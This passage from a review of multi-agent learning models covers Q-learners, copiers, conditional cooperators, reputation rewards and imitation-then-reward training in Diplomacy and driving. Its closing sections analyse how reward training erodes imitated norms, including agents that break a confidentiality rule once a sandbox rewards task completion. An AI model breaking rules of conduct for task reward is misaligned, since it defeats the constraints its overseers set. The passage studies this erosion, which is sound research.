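A small number of Q-learners can also lead copiers towards cooperation. *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality* (Sheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mixed Q-learners with what it calls tit-for-tat players on a grid of 10,000 agents. In each round, a tit-for-tat player picked one of its four neighbours at random and repeated that neighbour's last action, which is proportional copying with a conformity exponent of 1. The game had no punishment. Players scored 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.1 for defecting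 against a cooperator and −0.1 for cooperating with a defector.

| Share of copiers | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 29% |
| 50% | about 86% |
| 80% to just under 100% | nearly 100% |
| 100% | about 50%, as at the start |

Copiers alone stay near their starting level of cooperation on average. Adding a very small number of Q-learners was enough to bring almost everyone to cooperate, so Sheng and colleagues call the Q-learners catalysts.

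A rough calculation shows why these Q-learners cooperate. Defecting instead of cooperating gains 0.1 from each of the four neighbours, or 0.4 in total. Each copier next to the Q-learner then has a one-in-four chance of repeating the defection in the next round. Losing a cooperating neighbour costs the Q-learner 1.1, and Sheng and colleagues' discount factor is 0.9. With m copiers as neighbours, the expected loss is

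0.9 × 1.1 × m/4 ≈ 0.25m

The loss from one copier, 0.25, is smaller than the gain of 0.4, but the loss from two is larger than the gain. The agents' learned values follow a similar pattern. Q-learners with no neighbouring copiers preferred defection in every state, those with one began to choose cooperation, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state. The calculation leaves out later rounds, in which the copied defection could spread and increase the Q-learner's loss.

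Q-learners cooperated because their copying neighbours responded to them, and the copiers then spread cooperation among themselves. Q-learners next to each other still cooperated less, so cooperation rose as copiers replaced Q-learners. This cooperation did not depend on clusters, and none were visible in the even mixture.

Fan and colleagues' conformists rarely respond to a single defector. This may explain why a few Q-learners led them towards defection, while a few Q-learners led Sheng and colleagues' copiers towards cooperation. But the Q-learners also differed, because Sheng and colleagues' could see how many neighbours cooperated and revised their estimates more slowly, with a learning rate of 0.1. Changing only the copying rule in one of the models would test whether that rule explains the different outcomes.

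### Copiers with a threshold

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, used the same payoffs but mixed Q-learners with hard conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if at least a set number of their neighbours did. With four neighbours, a threshold of 2 or 3 amounts to majority copying with a rule for ties. When two neighbours cooperate and two defect, the agent cooperates if its threshold is 2 and defects if it is 3, whereas Fan and colleagues' conformists would in effect choose either action with equal probability.

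When everyone is a conditional cooperator, the rule for ties determines the outcome. If half the population cooperates at random, an agent has a 69% chance of meeting a threshold of 2 and a 31% chance of meeting a threshold of 3. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the population with a threshold of 2 reached full cooperation, while the one with a threshold of 3 reached full defection.

In Zhao and colleagues' model, Q-learners alone cooperated about 47% of the time, compared with 29% in Sheng and colleagues' model. The two models have the same learning rate, discount factor and amount of exploration. They differ mainly in what the agents record as the state. Sheng and colleagues' agents record their own last action separately, while Zhao and colleagues' record only the total number of cooperators, including themselves.

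| Threshold | Effect of replacing Q-learners with conditional cooperators |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | Cooperation rises steadily |
| 3 | Cooperation peaks at a share of about 30%, then falls |
| 4 | Cooperation falls |

At thresholds of 0 and 1, the conditional cooperators cooperate almost regardless of what a Q-learner does. The Q-learners exploited this and defected more than they would have among themselves. At a threshold of 3, a Q-learner's cooperation can help its neighbours reach the threshold, and Q-learners cooperated more when conditional cooperators were few. Once conditional cooperators were common, they mostly had one another as neighbours and kept one another defecting, so Q-learners had little to gain by cooperating.

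The peak at a threshold of 3 depends on the details of the model. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was above about 1.18, everyone defected whether or not conditional cooperators were added. The peak also disappeared when agents cooperated with a probability that rose gradually around the threshold.

Zheng and colleagues note in their review that studies of mixed learning rules often find a ratio of the two rules that produces more cooperation than either rule alone. The best share of copiers varies widely, from about 30% for conditional cooperators with a threshold of 3, to about 40% for Fan and colleagues' conformists, to above 80% for Sheng and colleagues' copiers. A ratio is therefore of little use unless we know how the copiers respond to defection and what the other agents learn from.

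### Agents who switch type

Sheng and colleagues also let every agent switch at random between copying and Q-learning from round to round. Agents updated their action values even in rounds when they copied. Cooperation was above 80% across a wide range of copying probabilities, and often close to 100%. With fixed types, some Q-learners are permanently next to each other and keep defecting, but random switching breaks up these pairs.

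Switching was riskier with Zhao and colleagues' conditional cooperators. At a threshold of 3, cooperation fell from about 75% to 25% when the probability of acting as a conditional cooperator passed roughly 33%, and to zero at about 41%. Near the first drop, populations with the same settings could end at either level. With fixed types, cooperation declined gradually. At a threshold of 4, cooperation collapsed suddenly at only 13%.

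Below the first drop, agents acting as Q-learners sometimes formed a cooperative patch large enough to meet the threshold. Cooperation then benefited everyone in the patch, which grew until it covered the grid. Between the first and second drops, such patches stayed small, and above the second drop none formed.

In Szolnoki and Perc's 2016 simulations, the results were the same whether conformists kept their role throughout or the role was reassigned at every game. This is probably because neither conformists nor payoff-based copiers remember earlier rounds. A Q-learner does remember them, so its experience while copying affects its later behavior.

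Sheng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also tested agents who switched type whenever their payoff fell from one round to the next. Sheng and colleagues' agents used both types about equally and reached nearly full cooperation, though cooperation later fluctuated somewhat as Q-learning agents tried defecting among cooperators. Zhao and colleagues' agents acted as conditional cooperators between 50% and 60% of the time. They cooperated at high levels with thresholds of 2 or less. With a threshold of 3 they did not cooperate at all, because switching had raised the share of conditional cooperators above 41%, the level at which cooperation disappears.

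## What happens when every agent uses both its own experience and social information?

In Hou and colleagues' model, every agent both copies others and learns from its own experience, and what it learns from experience depends on whether others copy it. Each agent plays the donation game with k neighbours. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action, either by copying or by running a trial.

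When an agent copies, it adopts a neighbour's action, with a slight preference for neighbours who earn more. Each neighbour has a weight of 1 − ω + ωπ, where π is the neighbour's payoff and ω is small, and the agent's chance of cooperating is the cooperators' share of the total weight. If ω is 0.01 and the agent has three cooperating neighbours who earn 8 each and one defecting neighbour who earns 12, it cooperates with probability 74.3%, compared with 75% if it copied a neighbour at random.

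In a trial, the agent switches to the opposite action for μ steps while its neighbours continue to update. It then returns to its old action unless the new one gave a higher payoff. To judge the trial, the agent may use the last payoff, the average or some other weighting.

### Why short trials teach defection

Suppose that c is 1, b is 6 and the agent has four neighbours, two of whom cooperate.

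| Trial | Payoff before | Payoff at once | Payoff after one neighbour copies the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defector tries cooperating | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| A cooperator tries defecting | 8 | 12 | 6 |

An agent that stops after one step learns that defecting gives it a higher payoff, but if it waits until a neighbour has copied it, it learns that cooperating does. If b were 3, one copying neighbour would not be enough to reverse the result. A defector's payoff would fall from 6 to 5 if it switched to cooperating, and a cooperator's would rise from 2 to 3 if it switched to defecting. One neighbour's cooperation adds b to the agent's payoff and the agent's own cooperation subtracts c·k, so a single copier reverses the result only if b/c is above k.

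Counting the expected copiers gives the same benchmark. A neighbour that updates by copying picks the trial agent's action about one time in k. If all k neighbours update once, the trial changes one neighbour's action on average, which is worth b to the agent. This count is rough because it ignores neighbours of neighbours and assumes that no other agent is running a trial. Neighbours also change their actions for unrelated reasons, so an agent can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single trial.

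Earlier models in which agents only copy successful neighbours had already produced the same benchmark, a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above k. In Hou and colleagues' simulations, cooperation nearly vanished when trials were short. As μ increased, the ratio needed for cooperation fell towards k, especially when agents gave most weight to the end of the trial. Hou and colleagues count cooperation as successful when it averages more than 50%, the level at which the population would stay if payoffs had no influence, so a population can pass the threshold without everyone cooperating.

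The effect of μ depends on the population size, N. Only one agent updates per step, so each neighbour updates μ/N times on average during a trial of μ steps. The model can also pick the trial agent again before the trial ends, and the agent then makes a new decision. When μ equals N, only about 37% of trials run to the end.

Agents in this model cooperate for a similar reason to Sheng and colleagues' Q-learners, whose neighbours passed defection back to them. An agent that breaks a cooperative norm keeps defecting if its neighbours are slow to defect too, and goes back to cooperating if they quickly do so.

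### Exploring only when dissatisfied

If agents run trials at a fixed rate, the threshold never falls below k, and more frequent trials make cooperation harder. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes a similar pattern in other models, where mixing imitation with rules that can introduce new actions hurts cooperation when conditions are already close to the point where it collapses.

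Hou and colleagues then let the rate depend on how well an agent is doing, reasoning that people satisfied with their situation rarely look for a better one. An agent's payoff comes from its cooperating neighbours, so agents surrounded by defectors should explore the most. Trials would therefore break up clusters of defectors more than clusters of cooperators. With k = 4 and μ = 500, the threshold fell below k/2, so cooperation succeeded at a benefit-to-cost ratio below 2. With short trials, the threshold stayed above k.

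The formula that Hou and colleagues print for this rate contradicts their description. It is

P = P₀·n/k

where n is the number of cooperating neighbours and P₀ is 0.05 in the main example. Under this formula, an agent with four cooperating neighbours runs a trial in 5% of its updates and an agent with none never does. A population of defectors could then never recover, because nobody would explore and there would be no cooperators to copy. A rate of P₀·(1 − n/k) would match the description, and the reported gains in cooperation suggest that the printed version is a slip. The simulation code is public, so a reader could check which rule produced the results.

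The corrected rule has its own bias, which favors cooperation. Agents stop exploring once everyone cooperates, so full cooperation is permanent, but a population of defectors keeps trying cooperation. Part of the fall below k/2 may therefore come from where the trials take place rather than from what agents learn in them. Trial length must also matter, since short trials didn't produce the same result.

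*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation rose when agents with low reputations explored more and those with high reputations explored less. It rose further when low-reputation agents gained more reputation for cooperating and high-reputation agents lost more for defecting. This rule differs from the one Hou and colleagues describe in how it treats a defector among cooperators. Such an agent earns a lot, so it would rarely explore under their rule, but its low reputation would make it explore often under this one.

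### Two experiments with different results

Hou and colleagues use their model to explain why two experiments on networks had different results. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues placed 400 students in groups of 16 on a virtual four-by-four grid. Cooperators paid €0.10 per neighbour to give each of their four neighbours €0.30. After every round, participants saw what their neighbours had done and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in 10 groups they changed every round.

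Cooperation began at about 70% and declined in the same way whether neighbours were fixed or changing, although fixed neighbours should help cooperators form clusters. Even people whose neighbours had all cooperated cooperated less than half the time themselves. Traulsen and colleagues attribute the lack of difference to spontaneous switching, where someone abandons an action that all four neighbours share. When simulated players chose at random as often as the participants seemed to, they also cooperated about equally with fixed and changing neighbours.

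In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014), fixed neighbours did help sustain cooperation. Participants sat on a virtual ring with two, four or six neighbours (k), and the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating (b/c) was also 2, 4 or 6. Among 1,163 people recruited online, cooperation was stable in the second half of the 15 rounds when b/c was above k, and kept declining when it was not. It also declined when b/c was above k but neighbours changed every round. A laboratory experiment with 109 people, 50 rounds, two neighbours and a ratio of 6 found the same difference between fixed and changing neighbours.

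People switched spontaneously in both experiments, but not equally often.

| Setting | Cooperators among cooperators who switched | Defectors among defectors who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, b/c = 3, k = 4 | 28% | 25% |
| Ring, b/c at or below k | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| Ring, b/c above k | 5.1% | 17.4% |

Many earlier models treat exploration as a random choice between the two actions. That is hard to reconcile with the bottom row, where cooperators abandoned a cooperative neighbourhood much less often than defectors abandoned a defecting one. In Hou and colleagues' model, long trials produce this asymmetry and lasting cooperation. With short trials, cooperators switch more often than defectors and cooperation declines, a pattern Hou and colleagues match to Traulsen and colleagues' results.

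The match to the grid experiment is weak. The 28% comes from only 45 decisions and has a margin of error of 7 points, so it does not differ reliably from 25%. Hou and colleagues also state that b/c was above k in both experiments, but on the grid b/c was 3 and k, the number of neighbours, was 4, as Rand and colleagues had already pointed out. By Rand and colleagues' benchmark, cooperation should have declined on the grid, so there is less of a conflict to explain and no need to assume that one group of participants was more patient than the other.

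The model matches the experiments better on the effect of payoffs. With μ at 600, its cooperators switch less often when b/c is above k, as Rand and colleagues' participants did. Defectors in the model switch more often, but the difference among participants (15.7% against 17.4%) was not statistically significant. Hou and colleagues claim only that the model and the experiments share general features. Everyone in the experiments chose at the same time, whereas one simulated agent updates per step, so there is no agreed way to convert μ into rounds.

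### Were people copying success?

Rand and colleagues' threshold comes from a theory of agents that copy successful neighbours, but people could show the same threshold without looking at anyone else's payoff. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns b − c·k, which is positive only if b/c is above k. If people cooperate as long as they end up no worse off than if everyone defected, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour would keep cooperating when b/c is above k and stop when it is below k.

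Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the grid experiment. The more a neighbour who had chosen the other action out-earned them, the more likely people were to switch to it, as they would if they copied success. About 75% of choices matched the highest-earning neighbour's action, but that neighbour was almost always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason appeared to be copying. When the researchers randomly reassigned neighbours in the data, matches were only slightly less frequent, although the difference was statistically significant.

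Participants were also moody conditional cooperators, and those who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Hou and colleagues' model produces a version of this pattern. If a defector still has many cooperating neighbours at the end of a trial, its defection has not spread, so it keeps defecting. A cooperator in the same position has evidence that its cooperation is spreading, so it keeps cooperating.

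Ezaki and colleagues' agents produced the same pattern by learning from their payoffs alone, so the pattern can't confirm the model. When Cimini and Sánchez added random changes to their agents' strategies, reinforcement learning was still the only rule they tested that reproduced all the experimental results. However, they did not compare it with a rule that combines trials with copying.

A higher b/c has not always sustained cooperation, either. Cooperation declined in the large grid experiment to which Realpe-Gómez and colleagues fitted their norm model, even though its ratio of 5.67 with four neighbours met a generalised version of the condition. Rand and colleagues discount this result because the researchers ran each network only once, with high-school students who may have experimented more. In another exception, participants had to work out the payoffs for themselves, which probably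 also made them explore.

### Reputation as part of the reward

Social information can also enter an agent's reward. In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule to improve structured cooperation* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026), Q-learners on a grid play the weak prisoner's dilemma and have a reputation between 0 and 100. It rises by one point when they cooperate and falls by one when they defect. The agent learns from

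reward = (1 − β)·payoff/(4b) + β·reputation/100

where β is now the weight on reputation. Dividing the payoff by 4b, the most an agent can earn, puts both parts on the same scale.

If an agent is not near either end of the reputation scale, cooperating leaves it two points higher than defecting would, which adds 0.02β to its reward. At b = 1.05 with four cooperating neighbours, defecting adds about 0.048·(1 − β). Cooperation therefore gives the higher immediate reward when β is above about 0.70. Reputation points carry over into later rounds, so patient agents need a smaller β to favour cooperation. In the simulations, cooperators took over most of the grid at β = 0.3, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95.

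Cooperation rose with β at every level of temptation that Du and colleagues tested, except when agents barely learned or barely discounted future rewards. The first exception is unsurprising, since agents that barely revise their estimates can hardly respond to rewards. Du and colleagues attribute the second to agents focusing on distant rewards and overlooking the immediate benefit of a better reputation. Between these extremes, a higher learning rate weakened the effect of reputation because agents gave more weight to their latest reward.

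Du and colleagues emphasise that they leave the game's payoffs unchanged, but a Q-learner learns only from its reward. When β is 1, the payoffs don't affect that reward and cooperating always increases it, so there is no dilemma left. Other agents also don't see or respond to an agent's reputation, so the reputation score could just as well represent private satisfaction from having cooperated.

### Caring about neighbours who cooperate

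In a model by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, neighbours' reputations do matter to an agent. They determine how much it cares about its neighbours' payoffs:

reward = (1 − r)·own payoff + r·neighbours' average payoff

Here r is the average reputation of the agent's four neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent learns only from its own payoff if its neighbours have all been defecting, and only from their payoffs if they all have a perfect reputation.

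Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, exploiting a cooperator 1 + g and being exploited −g. Payoffs are averages over the four neighbours, so defecting always gains the agent g. Cooperating gives each neighbour an extra 1 + g from one of its four games, which raises the neighbours' average payoff by (1 + g)/4. Cooperation therefore brings the higher reward when r·(1 + g)/4 is greater than (1 − r)·g, or

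r > 4g/(1 + 5g)

The table shows how much reward an agent gains by cooperating if its cooperating neighbours have a reputation of 1 and the others 0.

| Cooperating neighbours | g = 0.1 | g = 0.3 | g = 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.47 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The agents behave rather like conditional cooperators, although nobody programmed a threshold into them. Two cooperating neighbours are enough to make cooperation worthwhile if g is below 1/3, and three are enough for any g up to 1.

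In the simulations, everyone could end up cooperating when g was 0.42 or less. In the study of conditional cooperators described earlier, Q-learners with the same payoffs and the same kind of state, but no reputation, cooperated only about 47% of the time at g = 0.1. A little above 0.42, the population switched abruptly to full defection. At g = 0.47, some runs reached about 80% cooperation, while others with identical settings reached none.

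The table suggests that this collapse happens because large enough clusters of cooperators fail to form, not because cooperation becomes unprofitable inside them. An agent with three cooperating neighbours still gains from cooperating at 0.47. Defectors multiply early in every run near the switch, and cooperation recovers only if some cluster survives long enough to grow. In runs that collapsed, agents learned to defect among defectors, but they so rarely had several cooperating neighbours that their estimates for those situations stayed close to their random starting values.

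At some values of g just below the switch, nearly all agents defected at first and cooperation took over only after about 100,000 steps, so a shorter simulation would have ended with nearly all of them defecting. High cooperation also required a low learning rate and a high discount factor, as it did for Ding and colleagues' pairs.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that reputation can sustain cooperation without directly rewarding it. Reputation changes what agents are rewarded for, since an agent in a reputable neighbourhood benefits when its neighbours do. Hou and colleagues' agents learn only from their own payoffs, so their cooperation is harder to explain by the reward design.

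### Can reward training produce copying?

All these models give agents a fixed way of using social information. Ha and Jeong (2023), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, instead trained a neural network to work out how to use it. In each run, 100 agents searched for good solutions to a puzzle, where a solution was a string of 15 ones and zeros. The effect of each digit depended on seven others, so an agent that improved one digit at a time often got stuck at a solution that no single change could improve. At each of 200 steps, each agent saw the solutions and payoffs of three randomly chosen others, along with how common each solution was and how it ranked. The network then produced the agent's next solution, and the agent's own payoff served as its reward.

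The puzzle changed with every round of training, so the network could not memorise an answer. It passed through four stages:

- At first, agents searched at random and ignored one another.
- After about 1,500 training rounds, they copied the most common solution.
- By about 2,500 rounds, they copied the best solution they could see.
- After 3,000 rounds, they began to copy the best solution only if it was better than their own, and otherwise searched at random.

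The trained agents averaged a payoff of 83.03, compared with 77.54 for the best of twelve standard strategies, which also combined copying the best solution with random search.

Conformity appeared first partly because Ha and Jeong told the agents how common each solution was. Learning took longer when they left this out. Copying the majority worked better than random search, but agents stopped doing it once they had learned to use payoff information.

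In the last stage, individual and group interests conflict. An agent with a good solution is unlikely to improve on it by searching at random, but the others can copy anything it finds. If every agent only copied, none would discover anything new. Ha and Jeong describe the agents' willingness to search as long-term cooperation. But all the agents shared one network, so none could learn to copy while the rest kept searching. Training a separate network for each agent would show whether they still search when free-riding is possible.

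*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) proposes that people acquire their copying strategies in a similar way, by learning which features of others' behaviour are associated with reward. On this account, people would copy the majority less if they found that doing so brought little reward. Adjusting in this way makes them better at finding good solutions to a puzzle. In a social dilemma where everyone can see what others earn, the strategy that Ha and Jeong's agents settled on would lead a cooperator to copy the first defector who earned more.

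## Does an imitated norm survive later training for reward?

Ha and Jeong's agents learned to copy because copying earned rewards. Developers often train an agent to imitate first, using behavioural cloning, in which the agent learns to predict what people or other agents do in each situation. They then train it for reward, and may also penalise it for departing from the behaviour it imitated.

An imitated norm's survival depends on whether following it increases the agent's reward. Training for reward helps preserve a convention such as driving on the left, but works against a cooperative norm, which an agent can break to get more reward. Most successes so far involve conventions, or games in which cooperating increases an agent's reward at least some of the time.

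### Conventions that reward supports

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied agents that have to join a group with an established convention. An agent trained in self-play, with copies of itself, can settle on a convention that clashes with the group's. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore gave the agents a few observations of the group and combined imitation with training for reward, so that each update raised both the agent's reward and the probability it gave to the observed actions.

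In the traffic game, ten agents crossed a grid, earning 1 for each goal they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Without observations, some training runs produced groups that drove on the left and others produced groups that drove on the right. A newcomer could learn the group's side of the road from twenty observed actions, two from each agent, but it could not learn to drive from so few examples by imitation alone.

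Another experiment used a stag hunt, in which two agents earned 5 each if they reached a stag together, while either could earn 1 by collecting a plant alone. Pairs that trained only for reward never learned to hunt. Agents that also imitated a hunter often learned to hunt, and then earned more than those pairs. Imitation can therefore lead agents to a better equilibrium than they would find by training only for reward, and the higher reward then keeps them there.

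Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that a permanent pull towards observed behaviour can create equilibria that the original game lacks. They suggest reducing the pull to zero during training, although keeping it constant caused no problems in their experiments. A convention would survive this reduction because following it earns agents more reward, but cooperation in the donation game is an equilibrium only while the pull lasts, so it would not survive. Lerer and Peysakhovich limit their conclusions to situations where agents have no incentive to stop cooperating.

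### Reward training without a penalty

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player's units can support another player's attack or defence. Allies help each other against the rest, but a player can gain by betraying an ally. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and must signal their intentions through their moves.

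In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. They then trained it for reward in self-play, with no penalty for drifting from human behaviour. To measure cooperation, they counted how many support orders went to another player, and how many of those were effective, meaning that the attack or defence would have failed without them.

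| Players | Support orders that helped another player | Share of these that were effective |
|---|---|---|
| People in no-press games | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| Network after imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| Network after reward training | 9.1% | 5.3% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that effective help fell from about 7.5 to 4.8 in every 1,000 support orders. A single reward-trained network among six imitators won 14% of its games, while a single imitator among six reward-trained networks won 6%. Reward training therefore helped the individual as cooperation declined, as expected in a social dilemma. But effective support also requires two players to coordinate their moves, and the reward-trained networks offered support more often than the imitators did. Some of the decline may therefore reflect poorer coordination rather than a greater willingness to defect.

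Without a penalty, a cooperative norm can still last for some time if the imitator rarely breaks it. Paquette and colleagues used a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when the agent tries it and earns more than expected. In a simple version with two actions, the log-odds of defecting rise at a rate proportional to

g·d·(1 − d)

where g is the gain from defecting and d is the current probability of defecting. An agent that starts by defecting 0.1% of the time takes about nine times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%, because it seldom tries defecting and so seldom finds out that it pays. Both get there eventually. A norm that looks intact after a short period of reward training may therefore only be eroding slowly.

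### How the penalty sets the price of a violation

An agent penalized for leaving the imitated policy follows the prior rule described earlier, with the imitated policy as q. It becomes more likely to defect than cooperate once the gain from defecting exceeds λ·ln(q_C/q_D). If the agent imitated people who cooperated 99% of the time, this threshold is 4.6λ, so a gain of 0.9 is enough when λ is below about 0.2. Doubling λ doubles the threshold, while imitating people who defect a tenth as often raises it by only about half, to 6.9λ. The strength of the penalty therefore usually matters more than how consistently people followed the norm.

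Cooperation also depends on whether the reference policy stays fixed. Suppose the gain is 0.3, λ is 0.5 and the imitated policy cooperates 99% of the time. With a fixed reference, cooperation falls to 98% and stays there. If developers train in stages and use the result of each stage as the reference for the next, cooperation keeps falling, as it did in the group that copied its own last round. After ten stages, only 20% of choices are cooperative, even though the agent stays close to its reference in each stage.

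Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, prove a general limit on this drift. In the long run, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's average policy and the imitated one is at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the agent's reward. This is a weak guarantee for a cooperative norm. If the imitated policy defects 1% of the time, constant defection has a divergence of only −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6, so the limit rules it out only when λ is above about 0.22·D.

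### Penalised agents in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty while the agent was choosing its moves, without further training. When λ was 0.1, their agent predicted human moves in no-press Diplomacy about as well as a pure imitator, but scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. When λ was 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human moves better than the same kind of search without the penalty. Staying close to human play can therefore raise an agent's score when the other players behave like humans, so these results don't show that the penalty made agents give up a reward.

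*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the penalty to self-play training and kept the human reference policy fixed throughout. An agent that started from imitation but had no penalty drifted away from human moves as training went on, and its start in imitation helped it little. In games against a varied pool of agents, it averaged 15% of the points, compared with 13% for an agent that started from scratch and 28–29% for the two versions of Diplodocus, the agent trained with the penalty.

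Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game with one agent and six humans. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points and ranked first and third among players with at least five games. The agent trained without human data averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. These scores suggest that the penalty helped Diplodocus play with humans, but with margins of error of about four points, they don't establish that it is better than the best people.

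Diplodocus itself follows human play only loosely. After the first turn, it plays with λ at 0.0001. Scores run from 0 to 1, and at that λ it prefers a move that people choose a hundred times less often than another if the move raises its expected score by 0.0005. With λ at 0.1, the increase would have to be 0.46. When planning, Diplodocus assumes that players' λ values range from 0.0001 to 0.1. It considers at most 30 likely moves, which limits how unusual its choices can be.

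This design suits a game in which a player benefits from predicting its allies. Three experts judged the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. In the donation game, however, an agent would defect if it expected others to follow a cooperative norm but was itself only weakly constrained to follow it. Matching human moves overall is also a weak test of cooperation, because an agent could predict most moves correctly and still betray its allies more often than people do.

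### Penalised agents on the road

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained an imitator on 30 minutes of recorded driving, then trained simulated drivers in self-play with a penalty for departing from the imitator's behavior. A driver earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and nothing otherwise, and a collision ended its trip. The reward did not depend on following road rules or keeping safe distances, so any such norms the drivers followed had to come from the imitator or from the need to avoid crashes.

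Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the drivers one at a time among vehicles that replayed recorded human trips. The table gives the results on 10,000 traffic scenes that the drivers had not seen in training.

| Training | Reached destination | Collided with a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44% | 14.4% |
| Reward only | 67% | 27.3% |
| Reward with a penalty | 76% | 14.7% |

Compared with reward training alone, the penalty almost halved the collision rate and increased the share of drivers who reached their destination. Penalised drivers kept more distance from other vehicles and moved more like the recorded drivers. These habits are mostly conventions in this simulation, because a driver that ignores them risks crashing and losing its reward. The replayed vehicles could not react, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the drivers.

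Reward training removed some of the imitated behaviour despite the penalty. Replaying the recorded actions took vehicles off the road more than 12% of the time because the recordings contain errors, but drivers trained with the penalty left the road only 2–4% of the time. Removing imitated behaviour helps when that behaviour is a mistake. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is a mistake or a norm that lowers the agent's reward, so training would weaken a cooperative norm in the same way.

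Cornelisse and Vinitsky's penalty also measures divergence in the opposite direction from the one used in Diplomacy. The Diplomacy penalty discourages actions that people don't take, while theirs discourages neglecting the actions that people do take. For a norm that everyone follows, the difference is large. With the Diplomacy penalty, an agent that imitated unanimous cooperation never defects. With the reversed one, it starts to defect once the gain g exceeds λ, the penalty's weight relative to reward, and does so with probability

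1 − λ/g

If g is 0.9 and λ is 0.1, the agent defects 89% of the time. Jacob and colleagues did not find the form of the penalty critical in the games they studied, but they did not test a norm that has no exceptions and lowers the reward of agents that follow it.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses far more reward training than earlier work, combining 30 minutes of human driving with about 60 years of simulated experience, roughly a million times as much. The human data made the agents coordinate better with stand-ins for human drivers. Agents trained without it could drive aggressively through narrow gaps, while those trained with it waited for others to pass. A small amount of human data can therefore shape behaviour even after a great deal of reward training. Waiting delays a driver but also prevents crashes, so it is at most partly a sacrifice.

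### Large temptations and repeated ones

An agent penalised for departing from a fixed reference policy breaks a norm when the gain is large enough, however long it has trained. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies a learner that responds to the number of temptations instead of their size. The agent can either complete a task or observe a rule of conduct, such as not sharing a confidential document. Many copies of the agent face the same situation, and the environment then rewards one of the two actions. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m new copies, and the others produce none.

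Suppose humans reward the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A single copy does best by always completing the task, but if every copy did so, the population would die out the first time humans rewarded the rule. If a share f of the copies complete the task, the population's long-run growth rate is

ln m + 0.8·ln f + 0.2·ln(1 − f)

The population survives and grows fastest when f is 0.8, even though each copy earns a reward only 68% of the time. Brennan and colleagues prove that in every situation, the best share of copies completing the task equals the share of the time that humans reward it. The best share is therefore zero where humans never reward the task.

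The result holds only if all copies face the same outcome. If each copy answered to a different user and the users judged independently, the population would grow fastest when every copy always completed the task.

Brennan and colleagues compare three policies. An agent that always completes the task does best in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion, but its population dies out the first time humans reward the rule. An agent that weighs the task against the rule with fixed weights can avoid extinction, but if it gives the task any weight, a sufficiently valuable task makes it break any rule. The third agent counts past outcomes separately for each situation and completes the task with probability

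f = (α + k)/(α + β + n)

where n is the number of times the situation has arisen, k is the number of times the environment rewarded the task, and α and β represent the agent's initial expectations. The value of the task does not appear in the formula, so a larger temptation has no effect on this agent.

Brennan and colleagues call this way of learning from human rewards "socialization". The agent doesn't observe what others do, so this is not imitation in the usual sense. But an agent that counted how often people kept or broke a rule could use the same formula, and would face the same problem when later trained for reward.

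If humans have always rewarded an agent for following the rule and the agent then enters a sandbox, each new reward for the task pushes it towards breaking the rule. The table shows how long the agent keeps following the rule when α and β are both 1 and an evaluator checks one copy each time the situation arises.

| Times humans rewarded the rule | Sandbox rewards before at least half the copies break it | Sandbox rewards before a violation is more likely than not |
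|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times as much experience with humans makes the agent's usual behaviour a hundred times harder to reverse. But it delays the first violation less than tenfold, because the small chances of a violation add up while the agent still mostly follows the rule. The first violation comes even sooner if the evaluator checks many copies of the agent.

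Whether the rule survives also depends on the agent's memory. If an agent moves a tenth of the way towards each new outcome and gradually forgets the old ones, at least half of its copies will break the rule within seven sandbox rewards, however long humans had rewarded the rule before.

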